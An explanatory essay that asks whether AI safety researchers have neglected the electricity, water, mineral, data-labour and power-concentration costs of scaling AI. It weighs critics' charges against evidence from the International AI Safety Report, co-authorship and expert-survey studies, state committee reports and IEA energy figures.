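# Whether AI safety researchers have neglected the resource and concentration costs of scaling AI

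## The charge, the people who make it and the people it is aimed at

AI safety research is work on preventing accidents, misuse and loss of control involving advanced AI. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue what people intend), evaluations (tests of what a system can do, including for people who would misuse it) and related policy work. Since 2023 several critics, drawing on a 2021 paper, have charged that safety researchers study how models behave but neglect the electricity, water, minerals and low-paid data work needed to build them, and the concentration of money, machines and researchers in a few companies. Some of those companies employ safety researchers.

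### Scaling and what it consumes

Scaling means improving AI by using more computing power, data and money to train models and run them. A language model learns from a large body of text to predict the next word or character. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is a rough measure of its size. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) lists BERT, from 2019, with 340 million parameters and 16 gigabytes of training text, and Switch-C, from 2021, with 1.57 trillion parameters and 745 gigabytes. The number of parameters rose more than 4,600-fold in two years, and the amount of text roughly 47-fold. By 2025, training a leading model took over 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars in computing power, according to *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer.

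The resource costs of scaling are emissions, the electricity that chips draw, the minerals needed to make them, and the land and often cooling water used by the buildings that house them. These costs continue after training because every answer a model produces takes compute. Bender and colleagues thought that running a widely used model might in the long run cost far more than training it.

Scaling AI also requires data workers, who label examples, rate models' outputs, filter harmful material and test models, often for contractors. Companies use the ratings in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to favour answers that people score highly. Few organisations can pay for all this, so compute, capital, skilled staff and decisions about AI tend to collect in few hands. Concentration costs are the harms that result.

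### Two fields that seldom meet

AI ethics research studies present harms, fairness, accountability and the social conditions under which companies and governments build and use AI. It has different origins from AI safety research, although Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, say both fields formed in the mid-2010s. Safety research drew on Nick Bostrom's and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. Ethics research grew out of earlier research on how algorithms affect societies, and it gained momentum when systems already in use began to cause visible harm.

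*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early and influential technical agenda for safety, covered five problems. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) lists them as harmful side effects of a system's actions, loopholes in its objective, human oversight at scale, safe exploration while it learns, and reliability when conditions differ from training. All five concern model behaviour. An agenda of this kind leaves out subjects such as electricity supply, which is at least one innocent explanation for some of what the critics complain about.

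The two groups' institutions also differ. Ethics researchers have two conferences of their own, AIES and FAccT, which both began in 2018. Safety researchers have no peer-reviewed conference of their own (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*), and they publish much of their newest work as preprints and blog posts. Much of their funding has come from effective altruism, a movement that ranks causes by how much good it expects them to do.

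Few researchers work across both AI safety and AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller traced co-authorship in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that about 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field. They left out preprints, so the figure covers only conference papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who included preprints, found that 60 per cent of safety papers and 75 per cent of ethics papers never refer to the other field. Critics in one field can therefore sincerely believe that the other ignores an issue when it does not.

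### The charge and where it came from

The charge combines four claims:

1. Safety research ignores the resource costs of scaling.
2. It ignores the concentration of power.
3. It ignores the workers.
4. It does all this because of its own economic interests.

The claim about interests differs from the others because it proposes a cause for the neglect. It therefore applies only if safety researchers do neglect these things. Even then, it needs its own evidence, because people trained in computer science might overlook data workers without having any financial reason to.

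Most accounts begin with *Stochastic Parrots*, which Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru, then co-head of AI ethics at Google, wrote with two colleagues. The title refers to a program that strings words together by probability without reference to meaning. *Stochastic Parrots* took its energy figures from earlier work by Strubell and colleagues, who estimated that one training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. That procedure included an automated search through many model designs, so it doesn't represent an ordinary training run. A single run of the basic BERT model was comparable to one flight across the United States. Strubell and colleagues also reported that in English-to-German translation, a gain of 0.1 on BLEU, the standard quality score, cost about $150,000 in compute.

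Bender and colleagues added that climate damage reaches the poorest first, while the benefits of language models go to people who can afford a smart speaker and speak a language it handles. They asked whether it was fair that residents of the Maldives, or the 800,000 people hit by floods in Sudan, should suffer the environmental effects of ever larger English models when nobody was building comparable ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. High costs also limit who can do the research and which languages benefit from it.

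The paper addressed researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, and criticized that field's pursuit of ever larger models, not AI safety research. Its conclusion lists environmental and financial costs, research effort drawn away from directions that need fewer resources, and harms from the text that models produce. The list does not include data workers, and the paper treats concentration more as a problem of access to research than of political power.

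The safety field became the target in late March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. By early May it had 27,565 signatures, including those of Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk. It listed *Stochastic Parrots* first in a footnote supporting the claim that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" posed profound risks, although Bender and her colleagues had argued that language models do not understand language at all.

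They answered on 31 March in DAIR (2023), a statement on the website of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded. They traced the letter's "hypothetical risks" to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a main moral priority. They said the letter did not address three ongoing harms: worker exploitation and "massive data theft" for the profit of a few firms; a flood of synthetic media that reproduces oppression and damages the supply of information; and the concentration of power in few hands, which worsens inequality.

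DAIR's claim that the letter addressed "none" of the ongoing harms was too strong. The letter asks whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda, and says such decisions should not fall to "unelected tech leaders", which touches briefly on power. It also calls for watermarks on synthetic media, which DAIR welcomed. It does not mention the exploitation of workers.

Energy is not among the three harms, which is odd given where the argument began. Bender had named it separately that same week, Kahn (2023) reported for Fortune in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. She wrote on Twitter that the harms of large models included concentration of power and "damage to the natural ecosystem (through profligate use of energy resources)", and had never been about AI that is too powerful. Kahn adds that the 2021 paper contributed to Google's decision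 to fire Gebru. So the charge as people now repeat it draws on several texts, and none of these early statements contains all of it.

The claim about economic interests began with less support. The reply objected to leaving decisions to academics "who are largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley". That description covers academics enjoying the AI boom in general, and the reply gave no figures to support it.

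Others made overlapping complaints about the letter. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI's effects on society, said it overlooked the likely dominance of Google and Microsoft in the American market. Kahn reported that Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, suspected the letter would benefit the companies it was supposed to regulate. Bender has continued the criticism with Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, who studies the labour behind AI's data. In an opinion article for Scientific American, they called for research and policy that keep the focus on not using the technology to hurt people. Their book *The AI Con* is aimed mainly at the industry, and its publisher promises that it will expose the "exploitation and power-grabs" behind AI hype.

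A milder version of the charge appeared in a July 2023 Science editorial, "AI safety on whose terms?", by Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office. They objected to a narrowly technical approach and wanted a sociotechnical one, which places the risks of a technical system within the wider social systems it belongs to, according to the summary in Lazar's *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*. Without limits on advanced digital technology, they warned, people use it "to pursue power and profit", and rights and democracy suffer (quoted in Albergotti, 2024, *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*). Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* draws out the further point that the technical agenda cannot settle what accountability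 AI companies owe. Lazar and Nelson wanted to broaden AI safety rather than turn the discussion away from it, as DAIR's authors did. That November Lazar helped to organise a meeting of safety and ethics researchers, described in Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024).

Yudkowsky didn't want the larger field and told Albergotti that extinction risk and bias are different risks that need different names. Nelson replied that safety work on algorithms had always been broad and that others were trying to shrink it. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, likewise complains that public debate has come to treat safety as a matter of extinction alone. The choice of definition can decide the charge before any evidence is considered. If "AI safety" includes the social effects of AI, then much of ethics research counts as safety research and the field plainly doesn't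 ignore workers. If the term covers only extinction, the field ignores them by definition. Defining the field as work on accidents, misuse and loss of control, including policy work, avoids this problem.

### Three senses of neglect

"Neglect" is no clearer than "safety". It can mean silence, little work or wrong priority, and each needs different evidence.

Silence means not mentioning a subject. The pause letter, for example, does not mention electricity, water or emissions. Showing that a person or an organisation has been silent requires searching everything they have published, and a single clear passage refutes the charge. In *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute, which issued the letter, responds to the question of whether it was unconcerned about present harms. It lists "the concentration of economic power, adverse impact on labor"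 and environmental degradation among the harms AI systems cause. The page first went up on 31 March, the day of DAIR's reply, though the Institute calls it a live document and may have changed the wording since. The charge of silence about the environment is therefore true of the letter but not of the Institute. But mentioning a harm takes little effort, and the list does not show how much work the Institute put into addressing any of them.

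"Little work" means that people mention a subject but hardly research it. For example, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that AI's present effects on labour and the environment feature much more prominently in ethics papers than in safety papers. Counts of papers, grants or staff can show that there is little work if there is something to compare them with, and a substantial body of research by safety researchers would refute the claim. But such counts depend on the method used. For this comparison, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh coded titles and abstracts, so they would miss a safety paper that discusses energy use only in its later pages.

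Wrong priority means giving a subject less weight than it deserves. Bender and colleagues made a claim of this kind when they wrote that, at the scale of the models they discussed, environmental cost should be the first consideration. Someone who puts extinction first will disagree, and may have read every paper on data-centre emissions. No count settles the matter. The evidence that bears on it is about how large and how likely each harm is, and how much one more researcher could do about it, and even then people have to decide how to weigh those alive today against those who might live later. A defender of the present allocation would have to show that it holds up on reasonable answers to those questions. (The familiar argument that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harm goes further, since it is a claim about cause and effect.)

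The exchange of 31 March shows how easily the senses of the charge are confused. DAIR's statement said that the letter addressed none of the harms, which is an accusation of silence, but it ended by saying what the focus of concern ought to be, which is a claim about priority. The Institute replied with a list of harms that it also found concerning. This answered the accusation of silence but not the complaint about priority.

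### Who counts as a safety researcher

Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 experts in safety and ethics, accepting anyone who described their own work as relevant to the area. This included independent researchers and governance specialists who may never publish, so a study that counts papers will miss some of those people. The boundary between safety and ethics is also blurred. Kasirzadeh, for example, has written about both fields and lists Google DeepMind among her affiliations. Still, one can distinguish five groups, and there is no reason to expect the same verdict for all of them.

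Company staff are the most obvious target of the claim about economic interests. They also face limits on what they can publish. A former OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously, told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that this shaped which projects people took on. When company staff publish nothing on a topic, outsiders can't tell whether lawyers stopped a paper or nobody wanted to write one.

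Academics are in nearly the opposite position, because few universities can afford to train a frontier model. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Transformer that many researchers feel they must join industry to work on the best systems. The concentration of compute inconveniences academics daily, whatever they write about it.

Nonprofits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research rely mostly on donors, many with ties to effective altruism. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. If interests bias this group, the bias is more likely to come from donors' beliefs and from friendships with company staff than from a company's sales.

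Government institutes do not write their own mandates. In 2024 Albergotti described the American AI Safety Institute's mandate as ranging from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills, whereas Nelson thought the British institute had narrowed safety to technical questions about future systems. If either institute left out a topic, ministers or officials elsewhere may have made that decision.

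Another group is the campaigners, who include the Future of Life Institute and the activist group PauseAI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* mentions that PauseAI's American founder, Holly Elmore, has spoken at a protest against the AI race. The pause letter came from campaigners, so what it left out is weak evidence about what researchers in laboratories and universities study. Campaigners can also ask for something that would reduce a cost without mentioning that cost. The Future of Life Institute suggested that its pause could apply to training runs above a set amount of computation, which would limit the electricity any single run uses, although the letter never mentioned electricity.

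## How much attention safety research gives to resource and concentration costs

Some measurements help show whether safety researchers have said nothing about resource and concentration costs, done little work on them or given them the wrong priority. But most of these measurements cover research on AI risk in general, and few separate out the people who would call themselves safety researchers.

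### Two editions of one safety report

The countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England, agreed to support a shared review of the science on advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, who signed the pause letter, chairs the review. Its first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), drew on 96 experts, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. The report summarises existing research on general-purpose AI, which can perform a wide variety of tasks, and does not recommend policies.

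Its chapter on risks covers malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and ends with a part on how open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, affect AI risks. The six sections on systemic risks cover the labour market, the global divide in AI research, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright. The market concentration section also covers single points of failure, which are components whose breakdown stops everything that depends on them. Readers can work out how many pages each subject received from the tables of contents.

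| Subject | Pages in the 2025 edition | Pages in the 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | 11 | no section |
| Loss of control | 10 | 8 |
| Biological and chemical attacks | 9 | 7 |
| Labour market | 9 | 5 |
| Bias | 8 | no section |
| Market concentration | 5 | no section |
| Human autonomy | no section | 7 |
| All risks | 96 | 52 |

In the 2025 edition, the section on the environment was the longest on any single risk, a page longer than the one on loss of control. The sections on the environment and market concentration together took up a sixth of the chapter. One of the writers was Emma Strubell, whose energy estimates *Stochastic Parrots* had relied on. The best-known official document with "AI safety" in its title therefore does cover resource and concentration costs. However, neither edition has a section on data workers.

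These page counts are much weaker evidence about the amount of research. A review can devote eleven pages to the environment by drawing on energy analysts and climate scientists, even if safety researchers have hardly studied the subject. The writing group also isn't a sample of the safety field, since it included people from both sides of the divide between safety and ethics.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) limited the second edition to "emerging risks", which they define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. In a footnote, they acknowledge that the 2025 edition also covered subjects such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. The footnote does not mention market concentration, whose section was also dropped. Systemic risks now has only two sections, one on the labour market and a new one on human autonomy.

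In his foreword, Bengio gives two reasons for the change: careful analysis is especially useful at the frontier, where uncertainty is high, and a narrower report complements other efforts, including the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The second reason is about who should do the work, not how serious environmental harm is, and it's a good reason only if the UN panel takes the subject up.

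Most of the risks that were dropped fell outside the definition of emerging risks. A model's effect on jobs, or on people's ability to make their own decisions, depends on what the model can do. Electricity use depends on how many chips are running, so an old model on many chips can draw more power than a new model on a few. In effect, Bengio and colleagues kept the risks that come from model behaviour and left out those that come from building and running models, which is the distinction the critics object to. Market concentration fits this rule less well. Few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, so one could argue that this risk arises at the frontier.

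The missing subjects appear briefly in the 2026 edition's opening pages. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, writes in his foreword that the edition examines impacts on labour markets, human autonomy and "concentration of power", although no section has that title. The executive summary mentions energy as a bottleneck that could slow AI progress by 2030, but it considers only that AI developers might run short of electricity, not the cost to anyone else.

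The people consulted knew of the critics' concerns, so ignorance of the criticism does not fully explain the narrower scope. Alondra Nelson and Arvind Narayanan, who had both objected to narrow or misdirected talk of AI risk in 2023, were senior advisers to both editions, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh was in the 2026 writing group. A disclaimer states that advisers are not responsible for the result, but Bengio says that the new scope followed "extensive consultation".

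### What co-authorship can and cannot show

Roytburg and Miller measured how far apart safety and ethics researchers are. Because of how they built their sample, their method does not support the inference that each field leaves out the other's subjects, though people sometimes take such a gap as evidence of this.

They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI safety and ethics. They compiled 114 keywords for safety and 102 for ethics and kept the 11,831 papers that matched at least one. In a trial on 225 hand-labelled papers, the keywords let through too many irrelevant ones, so they had a language model judge from each title and abstract whether the paper was mainly about safety or ethics. That left 6,442 papers. They scored each paper by the share of its keyword matches from the safety list, which made 2,874 papers purely safety,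 2,959 purely ethics and 609 mixed.

Their main result concerns homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. Suppose five pairs of safety researchers, three pairs of ethics researchers and two mixed pairs have written papers together. Eight of these ten ties are within a field, so homophily is 80 per cent. Seven ties involve a safety researcher, and five of those, or 71 per cent, are within safety. Five ties involve an ethics researcher, and three of those, or 60 per cent, are within ethics. Both figures are below 80 per cent because each mixed tie is counted once for safety and once for ethics, but only once in the total.

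The real homophily figures follow the same pattern, at 83.1 per cent overall, 73.5 per cent for safety and 68.2 per cent for ethics. Homophily was significantly lower when Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the authors' labels, so chance alone does not explain the separation.

Co-authorship shows who works with whom, so homophily in the example would be 80 per cent whether the five safety pairs wrote only about the electricity used by data centres or never considered it. A field can study a subject thoroughly without working with a neighbouring field that also studies it.

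The keyword lists are another problem, because the ethics list includes "environmental justice", "labor rights" and "power asymmetry", along with "AI governance" and "AI regulation". If a safety researcher publishes a paper on the labour rights of data workers, those words make both the paper and its author more likely to be classified as ethics. The same would happen to much of the policy work that belongs to AI safety research as defined here. Sorting papers this way cannot show that safety papers cover labour rights, because covering labour rights is part of what makes a paper count as ethics.

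The separation is also less complete than the 83.1 per cent figure suggests. Roytburg and Miller restricted the author network to the 4,564 people with at least two papers in the sample, and 2,328 of them, or 51 per cent, had keyword matches from both lists, though sometimes a match was only a word in an abstract. The three homophily figures are exactly consistent if the network contains only two groups, which suggests that the calculation either left out ties to the mixed authors or assigned each of those authors to one side. In either case, the 83.1 per cent figure does not reflect how many authors had some connection with both subjects.

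Roytburg and Miller say in their abstract that 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of the connections between safety and ethics research, but their results table gives the figure for authors, not papers. The 5 per cent of authors with the most co-authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authorship that link a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. When the researchers' field labels are shuffled at random, the figure is still 86.4 per cent, a difference that is statistically significant but very small. Most scientific networks depend on a few prolific people, and this one would depend on them nearly as much if there were no divide between the fields.

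About 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs of researchers are linked within five steps of co-authorship, compared with 21.5 per cent in a randomly labelled network. But only 15.0 per cent of pairs within ethics are linked that closely, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to each other, on average.

So the study establishes a real social separation, but it is not evidence of silence, little work or wrong priority. It may help explain why people make mistaken accusations of neglect. Roytburg and Miller arguably make one when they write that landmark international reports on AI safety have largely neglected bias and fairness. They cite the 2025 edition of Bengio's report, which has an eight-page section on bias. Eight pages may be too few, but that is a complaint about priority and needs a different argument.

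Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared how often safety and ethics papers deal with labour and the environment. Their comparison is better evidence that safety researchers have done little work in this area, because it looked at topics rather than co-authors.

### What 272 experts know about and what they fear

The AI Risk Repository, a catalogue developed at MIT, includes both resource and concentration costs. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the repository's compilers sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into 24 types. One type is environmental harm, with data-centre energy and the materials and carbon footprint of hardware as examples. Another is "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits". No type is specific to data workers, but the one covering inequality and worsening employment includes "exploitative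 dependencies between workers and their employers".

The literature on AI risk therefore includes some work on resource and concentration costs. But the catalogue can't show how much of that work comes from safety researchers, because it also draws on ethics, fairness and governance.

Saeri and colleagues used the 24 types in a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk.

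The experts first said which of the 24 risks they had relevant knowledge of, and their answers are a measure of how much attention each risk gets. Only 34 claimed knowledge of environmental harm, the fewest for any risk. 125 experts claimed knowledge of misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals that conflict with human ones, and 48 of the welfare and rights of AI systems. Power centralization ranked seventeenth, with 80.

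This is decent evidence that people who study AI risk do little work on environmental harm. One obvious weakness is that an engineer who studies data-centre cooling may not consider herself an AI risk expert and so would never have joined the panel. The evidence also doesn't separate safety researchers from ethics researchers. By contrast, three in ten panel members claimed to know about concentration of power, nearly as many as claimed to know about cyberattacks and weapons.

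The experts then rated the severity of the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments carry on as they are, and again assuming that they make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risk.

Assuming nothing changes, experts ranked power centralization fourth in average severity, at 3.47 out of 5. The three risks above it are tied at 3.49, so its lower rank means very little. The experts gave power centralization an 18 per cent chance of catastrophe, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 12 to 25 per cent. Environmental harm is not among the five most severe risks.

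The order changes when the experts assume some mitigation. Five risks stay above a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, including environmental harm and power centralization.

| Risk | Experts with relevant knowledge | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, with mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 12% |
| Environmental harm | 34 | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 11% |
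| Inequality and unemployment | 66 | 11% |
| Misalignment | 125 | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 7% |

In this table, environmental harm has a higher figure than misalignment, the central worry of much safety research, but about a quarter as many experts. A critic could argue that, if the figures can be taken at face value, the field has its priorities wrong.

There are several reasons to doubt that they do. First, different groups of people produced the two figures. Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, and Saeri and colleagues accept that specialists may be especially worried about their own subject. The 34 people who rated environmental harm did not necessarily rate misalignment, and most of those who rated misalignment can't have rated environmental harm. With so few raters, a gap of three percentage points is weak evidence.

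In a fairer comparison from the same study, all 272 experts saw all 24 risks and could pick up to three that worried them most over the next five years. Power centralization came second, chosen by 23.5 per cent, behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 per cent. Environmental harm did not make the top five. Specialists and the panel as a whole therefore both rank concentration of power among the gravest risks, whereas the high figure for environmental harm comes from a small group who study it.

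A harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or reached an equivalent level on one of several other scales. Taken literally, the first two thresholds equate one death with $100,000 in losses. Spread over five years, $100 billion is about $2.50 a year for each person in the world. One panellist pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year each lost a year's work, the loss would qualify as catastrophic even in a future that was going well.

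The 12 per cent figure for environmental harm is hard to interpret because Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts which scale of harm they had in mind. On the study's environmental scale, a catastrophe means at least devastation across a continent. On its financial scale, it could mean a few years of costly damage and disruption with no deaths. The study warns that people may have focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify. Some may also have counted environmental damage that would occur without AI. One panellist said the risk "was already severe without AI" and that AI adds a significant portion to it.

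Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold from $10 billion after a trial with six experts, because some risks already do more damage than that every year. An even higher threshold would presumably have lowered the figures for risks whose likely harms are financial, and might have barely changed those for mass-casualty weapons. The figure for power centralization might or might not have fallen, depending on whether panellists were thinking of lost money or of what the study calls "authoritarian lock-in". That category is also broader than concentration costs, because it includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits.

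The researchers themselves say the 10 per cent line is arbitrary. The experts gave all 24 risks at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe after mitigation, so the five risks that stand out do so by a few points. These experts were chosen for their knowledge of AI, not for their forecasting record, and subject specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than good forecasters do.

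Only nine panel members worked at frontier AI companies, about 4 per cent of those who named an employer, which is too few to have produced these results. More than two-thirds worked at universities or other research organisations. Of those who gave a region, 79 per cent were in North America or Europe, while two people were in Africa and three in Latin America and the Caribbean. If *Stochastic Parrots* was right that climate damage reaches the poorest first, the panel included very few people from the places most likely to suffer it. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design but, according to the researchers, did not influence the analysis.

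Concentration of power has the strongest case for priority. It ranks near the top by severity and by general concern, and the experts expect much of the danger to remain even under sensible policy. A research agenda that treats it as minor is therefore hard to defend, although safety researchers have written about it themselves. The case for prioritizing environmental harm is weaker because it rests on 34 people and an ambiguous threshold.

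A risk's high ranking still isn't enough to decide what to work on. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would reduce each risk, or at what cost, and without that information nobody can say how much good another researcher would do. They also argue that problems such as power centralization arise from market structure, and so belong to competition policy, labour protection and governance "rather than developer safety teams". An alignment engineer could fairly cite this argument in her defence, but it is a weaker defence of the field as a whole, which includes people who work on policy.

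### A comparison with American state governments

Reports by committees that American states set up to examine AI can help show whether people outside the safety field pay more attention to harms that safety researchers may neglect. The committees have no particular attachment to that field, and the subjects they study include jobs, schools, hospitals and government services. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studied these reports and found committees in 31 states, 18 of which had published a report.

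The researchers recorded every risk that a report mentioned, however briefly, and matched it to the AI Risk Repository's 24 types. They could then compare the share of state reports that mention a risk with the share of the repository's documents that do. The version they used covered 65 documents. Because a passing remark counted as much as a chapter, the comparison can show which risks go unmentioned but doesn't measure how much work anyone did on them. Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge that it is also somewhat unfair to the states, since the repository's documents were chosen because they classify risks.

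In discussing climate, the states included high energy use among the risks of AI, and they also hoped for benefits such as better management of the electricity grid. On work, they worried about displacement and declining job quality. None of the researchers' examples for any sector concerns market power or the people who label data, although the examples are not a full list.

The committees generally said more about AI's benefits than about its risks. Migineishvili and colleagues scored each report from zero to two for how fully it discussed benefits and risks in each of nine areas. For government services, benefits scored 30 out of a possible 36 and risks scored 21. For agriculture, the reports described benefits such as higher crop yields and mentioned no risks.

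The clearest gap between the repository's documents and the state reports was on a different risk, that AI will pursue its own goals in conflict with human ones. This risk is mentioned in 48 per cent of the documents, but none of the 18 state reports cover it. The two were much closer on discrimination and toxic content, at 70 per cent of documents and 61 per cent of state reports.

Safety researchers could therefore accuse the states of silence, and their case would be stronger than most versions of the same charge against them. An ordinary explanation is that the committees mostly looked at how AI would affect services and industries in their own states, and a system with goals of its own does not fit neatly under health, education or transport. People who study model behaviour may similarly overlook power stations because they fall outside their subject. A more suspicious reader might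 suggest a motive, since eleven of the 18 reports gave economic growth as a reason for studying AI.

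## Energy, water and materials

Whether safety researchers give too little weight to AI's use of energy, water and materials depends partly on how large that use is. The two sides often quote figures that seem to contradict each other but can both be correct, because they measure different things. One figure might be the small amount of electricity used for a single chatbot answer, and the other the large amount used by a whole data centre.

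### How a larger model uses more electricity, water and metal

To train a larger model or serve more users, a company has to run more chips or run them for longer. The chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and removing the heat takes more electricity and often water. Many power stations also use water to generate the electricity. Before the chips can run, miners have to dig up metals and factories have to make the chips. Greenhouse gases come from the power stations, the factories and the mines.

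Training a model occupies a large cluster of chips for a long but limited period. Running it takes far less computation per request, but the requests continue for as long as the model is in use. In *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a review published by the German Informatics Society, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) report that training GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, used about 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity and emitted 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide. They add that researchers increasingly regard running models as the larger part of AI's operating footprint, which Bender and colleagues expected in 2021.

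The result also depends on which emissions a researcher counts. For BLOOM, an openly available language model, one team calculated 24.7 tonnes of emissions from the electricity used for computing alone, and 50.5 tonnes when it included idle machines and hardware manufacturing.

Estimates of water use vary even more. Training GPT-3 in Microsoft's American data centres could have consumed 5.4 million litres, according to an estimate that Schön and colleagues cite. Only 700,000 litres of that was for cooling on site, so a company that reported only on-site water would leave out 87 per cent of the total. Google counts only on-site water in its figure of 0.26 millilitres, about five drops, for a typical text prompt to its Gemini assistant. The French developer Mistral includes off-site water and gives 45 millilitres for an answer of 400 tokens (words or pieces of words). Mistral's figure is about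 170 times Google's, but the companies run different models and may be counting answers of different lengths, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the method.

Chip factories need very pure water for rinsing. TSMC, the largest chip manufacturer, withdrew about 105 billion litres in 2022 and discharged 71 billion litres of wastewater. Those totals include water used to make chips for phones and cars, so they are only a rough guide to AI's share.

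A standard server weighs about 16 kilograms, most of it iron and steel. It also contains about a kilogram of copper, 60 grams of tin, 1.2 grams of gold and 0.3 grams of tantalum. Mining even small quantities of these metals can do serious local damage. The Democratic Republic of Congo is a leading producer of tantalum, and mining there causes deforestation and landslides and releases radioactive substances into rivers. AI servers need more copper and aluminium than ordinary ones, partly for liquid cooling, but manufacturers keep their exact composition secret.

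Google's study of its own AI chips estimated emissions from manufacturing and transport at 208 to 585 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent per chip. These emissions nearly doubled between a chip released in 2020 and one released in 2024. For Mistral's Large 2 model, hardware accounted for 11 per cent of the emissions from training and 18 months of use. That share will grow if data centres switch to cleaner electricity, because the switch doesn't reduce emissions from making the chips.

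Discarded AI hardware is a small part of the world's electronic waste by weight. The highest estimate that Schön and colleagues cite for generative AI is 5 million tonnes between 2020 and 2030, or about half a million tonnes a year. The world produces 62 million tonnes of electronic waste a year and formally collects and recycles less than a quarter of it.

### What is known about the total, and what companies keep to themselves

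The most widely used totals come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, data centres consumed 485 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 485 billion kilowatt-hours, of electricity in 2025. This was 17 per cent more than in the previous year, which implies about 415 TWh in 2024. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* gives world electricity consumption in 2025 as 28,600 TWh, so data centres used about 1.7 per cent of it.

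These figures cover all data centres, including those that store photographs and process bank payments. Consumption by AI-focused data centres grew much faster, by 50 per cent in 2025, and the IEA expects it to triple between 2025 and 2030. The agency projected that all data centres would consume 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3 per cent of world demand. Its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, gives a slightly higher 1,000 TWh. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, AI accounts for about three-quarters of the increase.

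Shortages of grid connections, transformers, memory chips and gas turbines hold these projections down. The IEA does not expect developers to build everything they have planned. It sees more room for growth above the projections after 2030, if manufacturers resolve the shortages and people adopt the most energy-intensive uses of AI.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) has to estimate much of this indirectly. TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*, a Turkish report on the agency's outlook, describes the industry as notoriously opaque and explains that the estimates rely on worldwide shipments of AI servers. The IEA also used satellite images to track the construction of 93 large AI data centres. Their capacity grew from under 2 gigawatts to about 17 in two years and should reach about 50 when they are complete.

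Companies have released a few figures, but they chose what to include. Mistral published the emissions from a typical answer but not the energy it used. Google's study of its chips left out water and chemical waste, and by late 2025 no maker of graphics processing units, the most common AI chips, had published an equivalent study. Outsiders also lack reliable figures for how resource use divides between training and running models, which they would need to judge how much a limit on training would save.

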